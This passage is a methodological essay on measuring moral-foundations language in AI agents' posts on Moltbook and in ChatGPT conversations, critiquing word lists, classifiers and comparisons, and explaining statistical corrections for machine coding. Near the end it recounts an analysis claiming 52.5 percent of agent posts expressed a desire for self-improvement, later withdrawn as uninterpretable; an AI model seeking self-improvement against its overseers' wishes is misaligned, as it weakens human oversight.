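- Agents: (4.13 + 1.91 + 1.14) / 11.89 = 60 percent
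- Owners: (1.62 + 1.14 + 1.19) / 6.18 = 64 percent

Loyalty's share rose from 26 percent for owners to 35 percent for agents, and care's rose just as much, from 27 to 36 percent. The extra moral language therefore comes mainly from one binding foundation, loyalty, and one individualizing foundation, care, which doesn't fit a general shift toward either cluster.

The loyalty difference is more than 20 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The fairness difference is less than twice its standard error and may come from a few unusual accounts. At least one owner had a fairness rate of 1,000, meaning every word the software counted for that person was a fairness word. That account contributes about 16 percent of the owners' average.

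The loyalty difference is also small in absolute terms, at 2.5 extra words per 1,000. A typical Moltbook post has about 75 words, so agents used roughly one extra loyalty word for every five posts. At least half of the agents and at least half of the owners used no loyalty words.

### What counts as a loyalty word

Luo and colleagues adapted their lists from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The loyalty list has 19 entries, five of which name disloyalty ("betray", "traitor", "disloyal", "abandon" and "defect"). A few others, such as "patriot" and "solidarity", clearly concern loyalty. But it also includes "team", "group", "community", "together" and "collective", which people often use without any thought of loyalty. The care list includes "help", "safe" and "protect".

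The two foundations with the largest increases are the ones whose word lists contain words an assistant on a forum would ordinarily use, since assistants offer help and forum posts address a community.

The software also counts any word that begins with an entry, so "care" matches "careful" and "career". The sentences below are invented, but the matches are based on the published lists.

| Sentence | Words that match | Rate per 1,000 words |
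|---|---|---|
| "Hello, Moltbook community! Excited to learn together." | community, together | Loyalty 286 |
| "I help my human keep a small team organized." | help, team | Care 111, loyalty 111 |
| "Be careful: this command groups the files in order." | careful, command, groups, order | Care 111, loyalty 111, authority 222 |
| "I have been running since January on a single server." | since, single | Sanctity 200 |
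| "I kept my friend's secret, though it cost me the job." | None | 0 |

Only the last sentence describes an act of loyalty, and it scores zero. The sanctity matches come from the list entry "sin". If the software applied prefix matching to every entry, as the paper describes, common words such as "since" could account for much of the sanctity rate for both agents and owners.

Greetings and self-promotion were common on Moltbook. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 361,605 posts from Moltbook's first three weeks and found that introductions to the community were among the most frequent topics. One analyst sorted a sample of 300 posts, and about 120 of them promoted something or tried to build social ties. Five typical posts together contain one extra loyalty word, which a single introduction could supply by using "community" once.

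This makes friendly forum language a likely but unproven source of much of the difference. Counting each word separately would show whether it is. If agents also used "traitor", "betray" and "solidarity" more often than their owners did, the case for a real difference in moral language would be much stronger.

### ChatGPT and its users

The second study, *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), applied the ME2-BERT classifier, rather than word lists, to 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1 for each foundation. The study compared the assistant with the user in the same conversation, then compared the two speakers in each of 10,784 conversations between people. The effect size accounts for how consistently the difference appeared across conversations.

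| Foundation | Assistant minus user | Effect size | One person minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.029 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| Fairness | 0.030 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Loyalty | 0.052 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Authority | 0.046 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Sanctity | 0.043 | 0.18 | −0.005 |

The assistant scored higher on all five foundations, with the most consistent differences for loyalty and authority. Comparing two speakers in one conversation has a clear advantage over comparing posts with tweets, because the speakers are discussing the same thing. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that language models position themselves as "normative authorities" and put group cohesion ahead of individual concerns.

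That goes well beyond the evidence. A message about a king's commands can score high on authority without the writer claiming any authority. The differences are also between the assistant and the user, so they don't show which foundation the assistant favours.

Message length is a serious problem. The assistant's messages averaged 1,008 words and the users' 516. A longer message has more chances to contain something moral, and a classifier's score, unlike a word rate, doesn't adjust for length. If any 500 words have a 10 percent chance of containing an expression of loyalty, a 1,000-word message has a 19 percent chance, even though its writer expresses loyalty no more often per word. BERT models usually read only about 512 tokens at a time, which would limit this effect but would also make a long reply's score depend mostly on its opening.

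Mitiaeva and Xiao controlled for length when they tested whether moral language and politeness predict how closely the next message matches the last, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They report no such control for the difference between assistant and user, so it is unclear how much of that difference is due to length.

Their human conversations don't solve this problem. The pairs were equals chatting about a topic, and their messages were nearly the same length, at 63 and 60 words, so one would expect little difference between them. ChatGPT's users mostly ask and the assistant mostly answers, often by writing what the user asked for. A request for a wartime speech may be a single neutral line, while the reply is full of appeals to loyalty. A fairer comparison would use people who answer strangers' questions at length.

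The models are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each supplied 35 percent of the conversations, and the newest model was GPT-4.1 Mini. Overall moral scores were highest for GPT-3.5 and lowest for GPT-4.1 Mini. If that trend continued, the difference would be smaller for current models, but scores may also have been lower for newer models because users asked them for different things.

### Do lenient ratings conflict with loyalty language?

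In the vignette studies, by contrast, Kirgis found that models rated disloyal acts less severely than people did, and Oliver and colleagues got similarly low ratings. They gave 90 vignettes to six models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek V3, five times each. Loyalty violations had an average rating of 1.50 out of 4, the lowest of any foundation, compared with 2.86 for fairness. (They name liberty as the lowest in their discussion section, but their results contradict this.) They had no human comparison group, but people in the original vignette study rated loyalty violations 2.0 on average.

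Both results could be correct without the models being inconsistent, because the vignettes cover only disloyal acts, while most entries on Luo and colleagues' loyalty list are words for groups and togetherness. If the models' lenient judgments carried over into their writing, they would probably condemn traitors less, but neither study measured that separately.

The choice of human text also has a large effect. Agents in Luo and colleagues' sample used words such as "I" and "my" more often than their owners did on Twitter, at 35 per 1,000 words compared with 26. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found the reverse, with 18 per 1,000 words in Moltbook posts and 66 in Reddit posts. The two samples of Moltbook posts differ, but most of the reversal comes from the human text, because people telling stories on Reddit say "I" far more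 than people tweeting links.

Goyal and colleagues also matched the topics by comparing five communities that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit (consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people share personal troubles). They analysed 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit with LIWC, a widely used dictionary of psychological word categories. Its affiliation category covers friendship and belonging. Agents used affiliation words 23 percent less often than people did in posts, but 5 percent more often in comments.

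The large excess of group language disappears when agents are compared with people writing about the same topics on a similar forum. This is the best evidence that register and topic explain much of the Moltbook result. It isn't conclusive, because affiliation is not the same as loyalty, and people in offmychest write a lot about friends and family. Even after this matching, agents used "we" and related words twice as often as people did in posts, and 42 percent more often in comments. They may have been speaking as a group, perhaps as "we agents", or just using the inclusive "we" of a friendly explanation.

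Coder error could add to the excess, even with a trained classifier. In one of Mitiaeva and Xiao's examples, ME2-BERT gave "Men deserve to be called out for their injustices against women" a score of 0.99 on care, although the sentence is mainly about fairness.

A classifier trained on human text can also label an AI model's writing by its style rather than its content. Dube and colleagues used an emotion classifier that labelled 42.6 percent of the emotional posts and comments on Moltbook as fear. They read roughly 210 of the posts with that label and found that only 6 percent concerned a concrete technical risk. In many, the agent expressed uncertainty or wondered about its own existence. They conclude that the classifier was detecting a cautious, hedged style. ME2-BERT might similarly label an assistant's cooperative tone as loyalty, but nobody has tested this.

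The remaining possibility is that models really do favor loyalty more in their text than in their judgments. Showing this requires ratings and text from the same models. Oliver and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation with each rating and had an automatic coder label the explanations. On average, the label matched the vignette's foundation for 46 percent of explanations of loyalty vignettes, compared with 82 percent for care and fairness vignettes. Claude gave the lowest loyalty ratings (1.19) and had the lowest share of explanations labelled as loyalty (32.5 percent).

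If the coding is right, these models used little loyalty language in cases about disloyalty, which matches their lenient ratings. But the coding is too doubtful to settle the matter. The paper also reports that the coder found 92 percent of the loyalty explanations, but that figure is higher because the researchers compared labels with the intended answers. Models may also use less moral language of any kind when explaining acts they consider harmless.

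The conflict between ratings and text therefore comes mostly from differences in measurement. Everyday vocabulary and a poor choice of human text can explain much of the Moltbook difference. Message length and the roles of asker and answerer could explain much of the ChatGPT difference, though nobody has measured how much they contribute. There may still be a real difference between how models judge and how they speak, but neither text study is good evidence for it.

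### How much comes from the owner

Even perfect coding does not establish whose values a text expresses. An agent's post could reflect its owner, the files that configure it, the underlying model, the platform's instructions or a person writing under the agent's name.

Luo and colleagues mainly asked whether agents resemble their own owners. They ranked owners and agents separately by how often they used words for each moral foundation, then correlated the ranks. All five correlations were positive and statistically significant, at 0.054 for sanctity, 0.043 for authority, 0.038 for care, 0.037 for fairness and 0.023 for loyalty.

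These correlations are tiny. If you picked two owners at random and guessed that the one who uses more loyalty language also has the agent that uses more, a correlation of 0.023 would make you right about 50.8 percent of the time, assuming no ties.

Even that may overstate how closely agents' values resemble their owners'. Owners who write longer tweets tend to have agents that write longer posts (correlation 0.139). Most accounts use no loyalty words, so an account's rank depends heavily on whether it uses even one, which is more likely in longer text. If text length correlated at 0.4 with the loyalty ranks of both owners and agents, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.02 between those ranks (0.139 × 0.4 × 0.4).

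However, ten tweets are a very noisy sample of anyone's values. If the loyalty rates had a reliability of only 0.2 for owners and 0.3 for agents, the usual correction for noise would raise the correlation from 0.023 to 0.023 / √(0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.09, which is still small. The strongest sign of shared values is a correlation of 0.676 between owners' and agents' political leanings, found in the 29 pairs where a language model detected a clear leaning in both the owner's and the agent's text. These pairs are few and were selected because both sides were political, so they are weak evidence about the other 10,630.

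The loyalty result is also the least secure of the five. It loses significance when the analysis includes only agents without a public profile text, and narrowly loses it when Luo and colleagues compare agents with others that discuss the same topics. The first loss of significance means little, because the coefficient stays at 0.023 and the sample is half as large. For the other four foundations, the correlations among agents without a profile text were similar or slightly higher, so the profile text doesn't explain them.

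The posts reflected owners' lives more clearly than owners' moral vocabulary. A language model flagged 34.6 percent of the agents as having revealed something personal about their owner, most often about the owner's work. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the flagged posts and rejected 12 percent of them. The researchers couldn't check the remaining details against the owners' lives, so some may be invented.

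### Configuration files and platform instructions

Owners can influence an agent much more directly by writing its instructions. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default set-up. Four others differed from it only in their personality file, four only in the underlying model, and four only in their rules for autonomy and memory.

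The personality file had the largest effect on style. An agent called Oracle, whose file contained instructions to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per message, and one called Explainer averaged 261. Across the five models, the averages ranged from 92 words for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7. Changing the rules for autonomy and memory made less difference, with averages between 66 and 93 words.

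Wilson and colleagues did not measure moral foundations, and they had only one agent per set-up, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in a particular week. The personality agents also received a prompt at every session to engage according to their file. Still, the experiment shows how an agent can follow its owner's written instructions closely while its word rates barely correlate with the owner's tweets. For example, an owner might tweet about football but configure an agent to explain programming.

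Many agents share the same instructions, which contain moral-sounding words. OpenClaw's default personality file tells the agent to be "genuinely helpful", to be careful with public actions and to treat access to its owner's life with respect. "Helpful" and "careful" match Luo and colleagues' care list, and "respect" matches their authority list. An agent that repeats this language will look more caring and more respectful of authority, regardless of who owns it.

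Moltbook also instructs agents to upvote generously and leave thoughtful comments. Dube and colleagues inspected the full input of one OpenClaw agent and found about 25,300 tokens of fixed material, including identity files, tool descriptions and the Moltbook instructions, which the agent fetches at every session. A typical post that the agent might answer has about 200 tokens, less than 1 percent of the total.

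They argue that this fixed material largely determines what agents write. The token counts can't establish that, since a short post may affect the reply more than thousands of tokens about tools. Nobody has removed the platform's directions and measured how the agents' writing changes. Wilson and colleagues gave all thirteen agents the same custom directions, so their experiment can't show the effect of those directions either.

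However, the shared instructions fit the pattern in Luo and colleagues' data. Agents as a group used far more care and loyalty words than their owners, but differences between owners barely predicted differences between agents. A cause common to nearly all the agents would produce this pattern. The possible causes are the platform's directions, OpenClaw's default files, tendencies that language models share, and the forum format.

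### Stated personas, busy agents and hidden people

Many agents have a public description of their identity and interests, but it is a poor guide to what they write. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar in meaning each agent's posts and comments were to its description, and counted a match only if it was closer than 95 percent of random pairings. By this test, 5.8 percent of posts and 11.0 percent of comments matched. Since 5 percent would match by chance, posts fit their own agent's description hardly better than another agent's.

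The match also weakened over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the whole week, slightly below the median of 0.491 for random pairings. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents drifting away from their personas.

The result may partly reflect spam. Commands for creating a digital token made up 57 percent of posts in the whole dataset, most of them from a single day in February, and such commands can't express a persona. The measure also captures topics more than values, so an agent described as a loyal friend to gardeners could write loyally about software and still fail the test. For a study of moral language, the result is mainly a reason not to treat an agent's description as a record of its values.

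Averages over posts raise a different problem because a few agents write much of the text. In the five communities that Goyal and colleagues studied, the busiest 1 percent of agents produced 47.7 percent of the posts and comments, and one agent wrote 4,219 of them. On Reddit, the busiest 1 percent of people produced 13.5 percent. The loyalty rate across all Moltbook text could therefore change if a few owners edited their files. Luo and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent equal weight.

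Communities can also seem to have the same values because the same authors write in several of them. On Moltbook, a third of the agents wrote in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5 percent of the people on Reddit. This overlap accounts for much of the apparent uniformity of the AI text. A classifier identified the community a text came from 60 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74 percent on Reddit, but accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80 percent when Goyal and colleagues kept only agents that wrote in a single community.

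Some of the "agents" may have been people. According to Dube and colleagues, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found signs of human influence in 54.8 percent of agents. That influence could range from suggesting a topic to dictating a post. If owners wrote the posts, it would be unsurprising that agents resembled their owners.

To test whether human involvement explained their results, Luo and colleagues removed 942 agents whose posting times looked human, for example because they went silent at night. Of the 37 significant correlations across all their measures, 36 remained. When a stricter filter removed 2,142 agents, 32 remained. But half of the agents had posted no more than twice, which is too little to reveal a daily rhythm. The filters could also miss owners who dictate posts and let the software publish them at four in the morning.

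If people secretly wrote some of the agents' posts, that would be a bigger problem for the correlations than for the loyalty rates. People writing as themselves would bring the agents' average closer to their owners' and make the difference smaller. They could increase the difference only if they wrote differently on Moltbook than on Twitter, for instance by using their agents to recruit for a "community" around a new token.

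## Designing a study whose result could be believed

Two studies found more loyalty language in AI text, but neither reports having people check the automatic moral scores for that text. This check is essential, though it can't fix a comparison between texts that differ in topic or purpose. Researchers therefore have to choose comparable texts first, then measure how often the automatic coder errs on each kind of text.

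### Fixing the claim and choosing the texts

"Agents are more loyal than people" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that agents express loyalty to a group in a larger share of their replies than people do, when the replies are 50 to 150 words long and answer questions about programming. Before seeing any results, researchers should write down the claim, the coding rules and the smallest difference that would matter. They should also decide whether to count praise of loyalty and condemnation of betrayal separately, since the loyalty puzzle depends partly on counting them together.

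Researchers should compare the agents' text with human text from the same genre, such as answers with answers and introductions with introductions. They can match each agent reply to a human reply on the same topic and of similar length. Matching narrows the question, however, and if agents express loyalty mainly by bringing up teamwork in conversations about something else, matching on topic will hide part of the difference between agents and humans.

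More accurate coding can't fix a comparison between poorly matched conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different prompts. One prompt allowed the models to answer hypothetically. The more careful labels showed a 15-point difference between that prompt and another, but Crayton set it aside because the two prompts asked for different things.

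Before sampling, researchers should remove text that nobody composed for the occasion, such as token-minting commands, copied instructions and automatic signatures, and keep only one message from each near-identical set. The same rules must apply to the human text, which also contains spam. Stock greetings such as "Hello, community" are a harder case because agents do write them, so it makes sense to publish the result with and without them.

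The sample of each kind of text should be random. Picking popular posts, or posts that look morally interesting, changes both how common loyalty is in the sample and how hard it is to code. Crayton's automatic coder had an F1 of 0.67 on a sample chosen to contain difficult cases and 0.92 on a balanced one.

### Hand-coding without knowing the source

People should code the human and agent texts in one shuffled set, without usernames, dates or platform names. Phrases such as "my human" also reveal the source, so researchers may have to replace them with neutral wording. Afterwards, coders can guess whether a human or an agent wrote each text. If they guess well, their expectations may have influenced their labels, and researchers should check whether the difference between human and agent texts persists among those whose source the coders got wrong.

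At least two people should code each text, and the study should report kappa separately for human and agent text. The coders must not see the automatic coder's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its labelling form, which showed people the model's verdict and so pulled their labels toward it.

### How unequal errors create a difference

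Suppose that 10 percent of human texts and 10 percent of agent texts express loyalty. The automatic coder finds 70 percent of the loyalty texts in both sets, so its sensitivity is 0.70. Its specificity is 0.95 on human text but only 0.85 on agent text, perhaps because it mistakes agents' talk of teams for loyalty. In 1,000 texts of each kind, it would mark the following:

| | Human text | Agent text |
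|---|---|---|
| Loyalty texts correctly marked | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Other texts wrongly marked | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Total marked | 115 (11.5%) | 205 (20.5%) |

Agents appear to express loyalty nearly twice as often as people, although the true rates are identical. Yet the coder codes 88 percent of the 2,000 texts correctly, and a reader who saw only that figure might be reassured.

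The correction follows from how the observed rate arises. It consists of the loyalty texts the coder finds plus the other texts it wrongly marks:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

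true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- Human text: (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 0.10
- Agent text: (0.205 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.55 = 0.10

Both corrected rates are 10 percent, and the difference disappears.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The coder therefore overstates loyalty when its true rate is below 14 percent in the human text (0.05 / 0.35) or 33 percent in the agent text (0.15 / 0.45). Most moral foundations are rare in ordinary messages, so raw machine rates will usually be too high.

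Error rates that are equal on both kinds of text still shrink a true difference, as they do with word lists. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 on both, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as 6.5.

The coder's errors should be measured separately on human text and agent text. In the example, using the error rates from human text for both sets would leave the human estimate at 10 percent but turn the agents' 20.5 percent into (0.205 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 23.8 percent. This would increase the false difference from 9 points to almost 14.

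*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which sharing error rates between groups reversed a result. A language model graded two other models' answers to exam questions, and the corrected scores favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends comparing Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) between the groups. A clear difference rules out sharing error rates, but sharing them can still be unsafe when J matches. For example, a coder with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 has the same J as one with 0.70 and 0.95, yet it wrongly marks three times as many texts as positive.

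Crayton's study suggests how large the problem can be. The automatic coder had an F1 of 0.92 overall but marked 3 to 33 percent of the negative cases as positive, depending on the prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, that spread could be due to chance. Firmer evidence comes from 300 matched cases, where the automatic labels showed a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while more careful labels showed 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. However, the careful labels came from another language model, so the study doesn't show which set people would agree with.

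### When the correction fails

The formula needs good estimates of the error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one collection of films from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate means the coder marked fewer texts than its estimated false-positive rate alone would produce. Setting it to zero, as some researchers do, hides evidence that the estimated error rates may be wrong.

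No formula can correct a coder's results if the coder marks nothing at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker that reported no defects in one set of conversations. Similarly, we can't learn how common sanctity is in agents' messages from a coder that never marks it.

Even with usable estimates, the corrected result can be too imprecise to support a conclusion. When Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labels per prompt, the difference fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95 percent interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

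### Combining hand labels with machine labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a more efficient way to use a hand-coded random sample. The method takes the machine's rate for the large set and subtracts the amount by which the machine overstated the rate in the hand-coded sample. In the example, the machine marks 20.5 percent of all the agent texts. If it marks 82 of the 400 hand-coded texts and people mark 40, it overstates the rate by 10.5 points, so the corrected rate is 20.5 − 10.5 = 10 percent. The method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

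A poor coder can add more noise than information, however. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adjusts how much weight the machine labels get:

estimate = hand-coded rate + λ × (machine rate in the large set − machine rate in the hand-coded sample)

The estimate uses only the hand codes if λ is 0 and matches the original method's if λ is 1. The best value for the agent text in the example is about 0.29. Suppose the machine marks 22.5 percent of the hand-coded sample as loyalty but 20.5 percent of the large set. The sample probably contains slightly too many loyalty texts, so the method lowers the hand-coded rate by 0.29 × 2, or about 0.6 percentage points.

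The table applies published variance formulas to the example, with 400 hand-coded texts and 10,000 others of each kind. The true difference is zero.

| Method | Expected difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 9.0 points | ±1.0 |
| Hand labels only | 0 | ±4.2 |
| Misclassification correction | 0 | ±7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | 0 | ±3.6 |

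The most precise method gives the wrong answer. The misclassification correction is less precise than using the hand labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the machine's errors and then divides by 0.65 or 0.55, which magnifies the noise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this correction in large samples.

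The correction remains useful when the hand-coded texts aren't a random sample of the texts under study. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if loyalty is more common in the hand-coded set, as long as the coder's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets of texts. Readers can apply it to a published rate if the paper reports the coder's error rates.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, suits studies that relate the labels to other variables, such as the agent's model or the length of its message. It first predicts the human label for every text from the machine label and anything else known about the text. It then adjusts the prediction for each hand-coded text:

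adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of hand-coding

Suppose the loyalty prediction for a marked agent text is 0.34 and researchers hand-code one such text in ten. If people judge that a hand-coded text expresses loyalty, its adjusted label is 0.34 + 0.66 / 0.10 = 6.94. Otherwise identical texts that nobody hand-coded keep the label 0.34. The average is 0.1 × 6.94 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 1, which is the correct label. This works even when the predictions are bad, because the researchers know how likely they were to choose each text.

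Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 collections of text with 100 hand labels each. In a collection about misinformation, the language model labeled 78 percent of the texts correctly, but the rate estimated from its labels alone was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate in less than 1 percent of trials. When they applied the method, the average error was close to zero and the intervals contained the true rate in 96 percent of trials.

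Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two approaches on four other collections. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference, but on one collection it did worse than hand labels alone, and the researchers couldn't identify why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. The researchers were estimating regressions with five coefficients, which probably explains why they needed more labels than Egami and colleagues needed to estimate a single rate. For a simple comparison of loyalty rates, PPI++ is the safer choice.

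### How many texts people need to code

The number depends on how common the foundation is and on the smallest difference worth detecting. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for calculating it. The table uses the example's error rates and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True rates (people, agents) | Texts of each kind, hand labels only | Texts of each kind, PPI++ |
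|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 140 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | about 490 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 | about 3,500 |

Using machine labels alongside human ones reduces the hand-coding needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two. For a rare foundation, this correlation is low because most of the texts the machine marks are false positives, so the machine labels help least where hand-coding takes the most work.

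Sensitivity is also hard to measure when a foundation is rare. If 10 percent of 400 texts express loyalty, the estimate is based on only those 40 texts, and a sensitivity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If 2 percent express it, the estimate is based on only eight texts.

Researchers can find more cases by hand-coding a larger share of the texts the machine marked than of the rest. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 human texts express loyalty. The machine coder in the example would mark 630 texts, 140 of which really express it. Hand-coding 200 of these 630 and 200 of the rest would turn up about 46 loyalty texts, compared with about 8 in a random sample of 400. The raw share, 46 of 400, overstates how common loyalty is, so researchers need to weight each text by the inverse of its chance of being picked.

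Even so, the margin of error for the loyalty rate shrinks by only about a fifth. Each unmarked text in the sample stands for 47 others, so a single loyalty text that the machine missed changes the estimate a lot. Skipping the unmarked texts to save effort would be a mistake, because nobody would then know how much the machine missed.

### Why related agents are not independent

All the figures above assume independent texts, but an owner's instructions affect every message an agent writes. If messages from the same agent correlate at 0.2, the usual correction for clustered data treats 400 messages, 20 from each of 20 agents, as equivalent to 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to hand-code one randomly chosen message per owner, which also prevents a few busy accounts from dominating the result.

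When the data include several messages per owner, researchers can calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap. They draw owners at random with replacement, take all the messages of each owner drawn, recalculate the corrected rate, and repeat this thousands of times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with 82 scientific papers, because reviews of the same paper are related, as messages from the same owner are. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redrew the papers and also varied the coder's sensitivity and specificity, since these were estimated from a limited number of labels. An interval that ignores the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity will be too narrow.

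Agents that run on the same model are also related, even if their owners have no connection, and resampling owners doesn't account for this. The study should therefore report the rate for each model and limit its claim to those models.

### Repeating the analysis with a second coder

A widely read analysis of Moltbook shows what can happen without these checks. In early February 2026, its author reported that 52.5 percent of posts expressed a desire for self-improvement and called the finding a wake-up call. The author had used a language model to judge whether 1,000 of 16,844 posts each displayed any of 48 traits relevant to AI safety. A reader who looked through the code said the model was GPT-4.1 nano and could answer only yes or no.

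Sampling error would account for only about 3 points either way. But when the author reran the analysis with other language models, the rates for several traits, including this one, changed by roughly 20 to 30 percent. The author then added a notice that the results were not interpretable, and wrote that he or she would have caught the error before publication by spending a day building an evaluation set. The trait often stayed among the ten most common, so its ranking was more robust than its percentage.

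Under the correction formula, the observed 52.5 percent is compatible with very different true rates. If sensitivity were 0.90 and specificity 0.60, the true rate would be 25 percent. If sensitivity were 0.70 and specificity 0.95, it would be 73 percent. Nobody had measured either error rate, so the data can't distinguish between these cases.

Labels from language models often lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 language models to repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant difference in 94 percent of the cases where none existed. The models date from 2025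 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer errors, but researchers can still choose among them.

Researchers should name two coding models from different developers, with their exact prompts, before the analysis, and publish both results. The raw rates may differ, but the corrected ones should agree within their margins of error. Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the share of real effects that researchers would miss by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected difference that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that agents and people are alike.

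Using two machine coders can't reveal a mistake in the human labels, because both corrections depend on those labels. A second team should therefore recode some of the texts. Some texts will still have more than one reasonable reading, and Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all of these first as negative and then as positive, and reporting the resulting range. If 6 of 100 agent texts clearly express loyalty and 8 more arguably do, the rate is between 6 and 14 percent. If 7 of 100 human texts clearly express it and 4 more arguably do, the rate is between 7 and 11 percent. These ranges overlap, so the study can't establish which group expresses loyalty more often.

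### A checklist for published claims

- Is the claim about words, about the moral concerns a text expresses, or about the agent's values, and does the evidence match it?
- Did people and agents write about the same topics, in the same genre and at similar length?
- What did the researchers do about templates, duplicates and very active accounts?
- Did people who didn't know the source hand-code a random sample of both kinds of text?
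- Does the paper give the coder's sensitivity and specificity separately for human and agent text, and does the difference survive the correction?
- If it gives no error rates, how large a gap in specificity would explain the whole result? For a foundation present in 10 percent of texts, a 10-point gap creates a 9-point difference.
- Do the margins include uncertainty from the hand labels, and do they treat messages from the same owner or model as related?
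- Did a second coder, chosen in advance, give the same answer?
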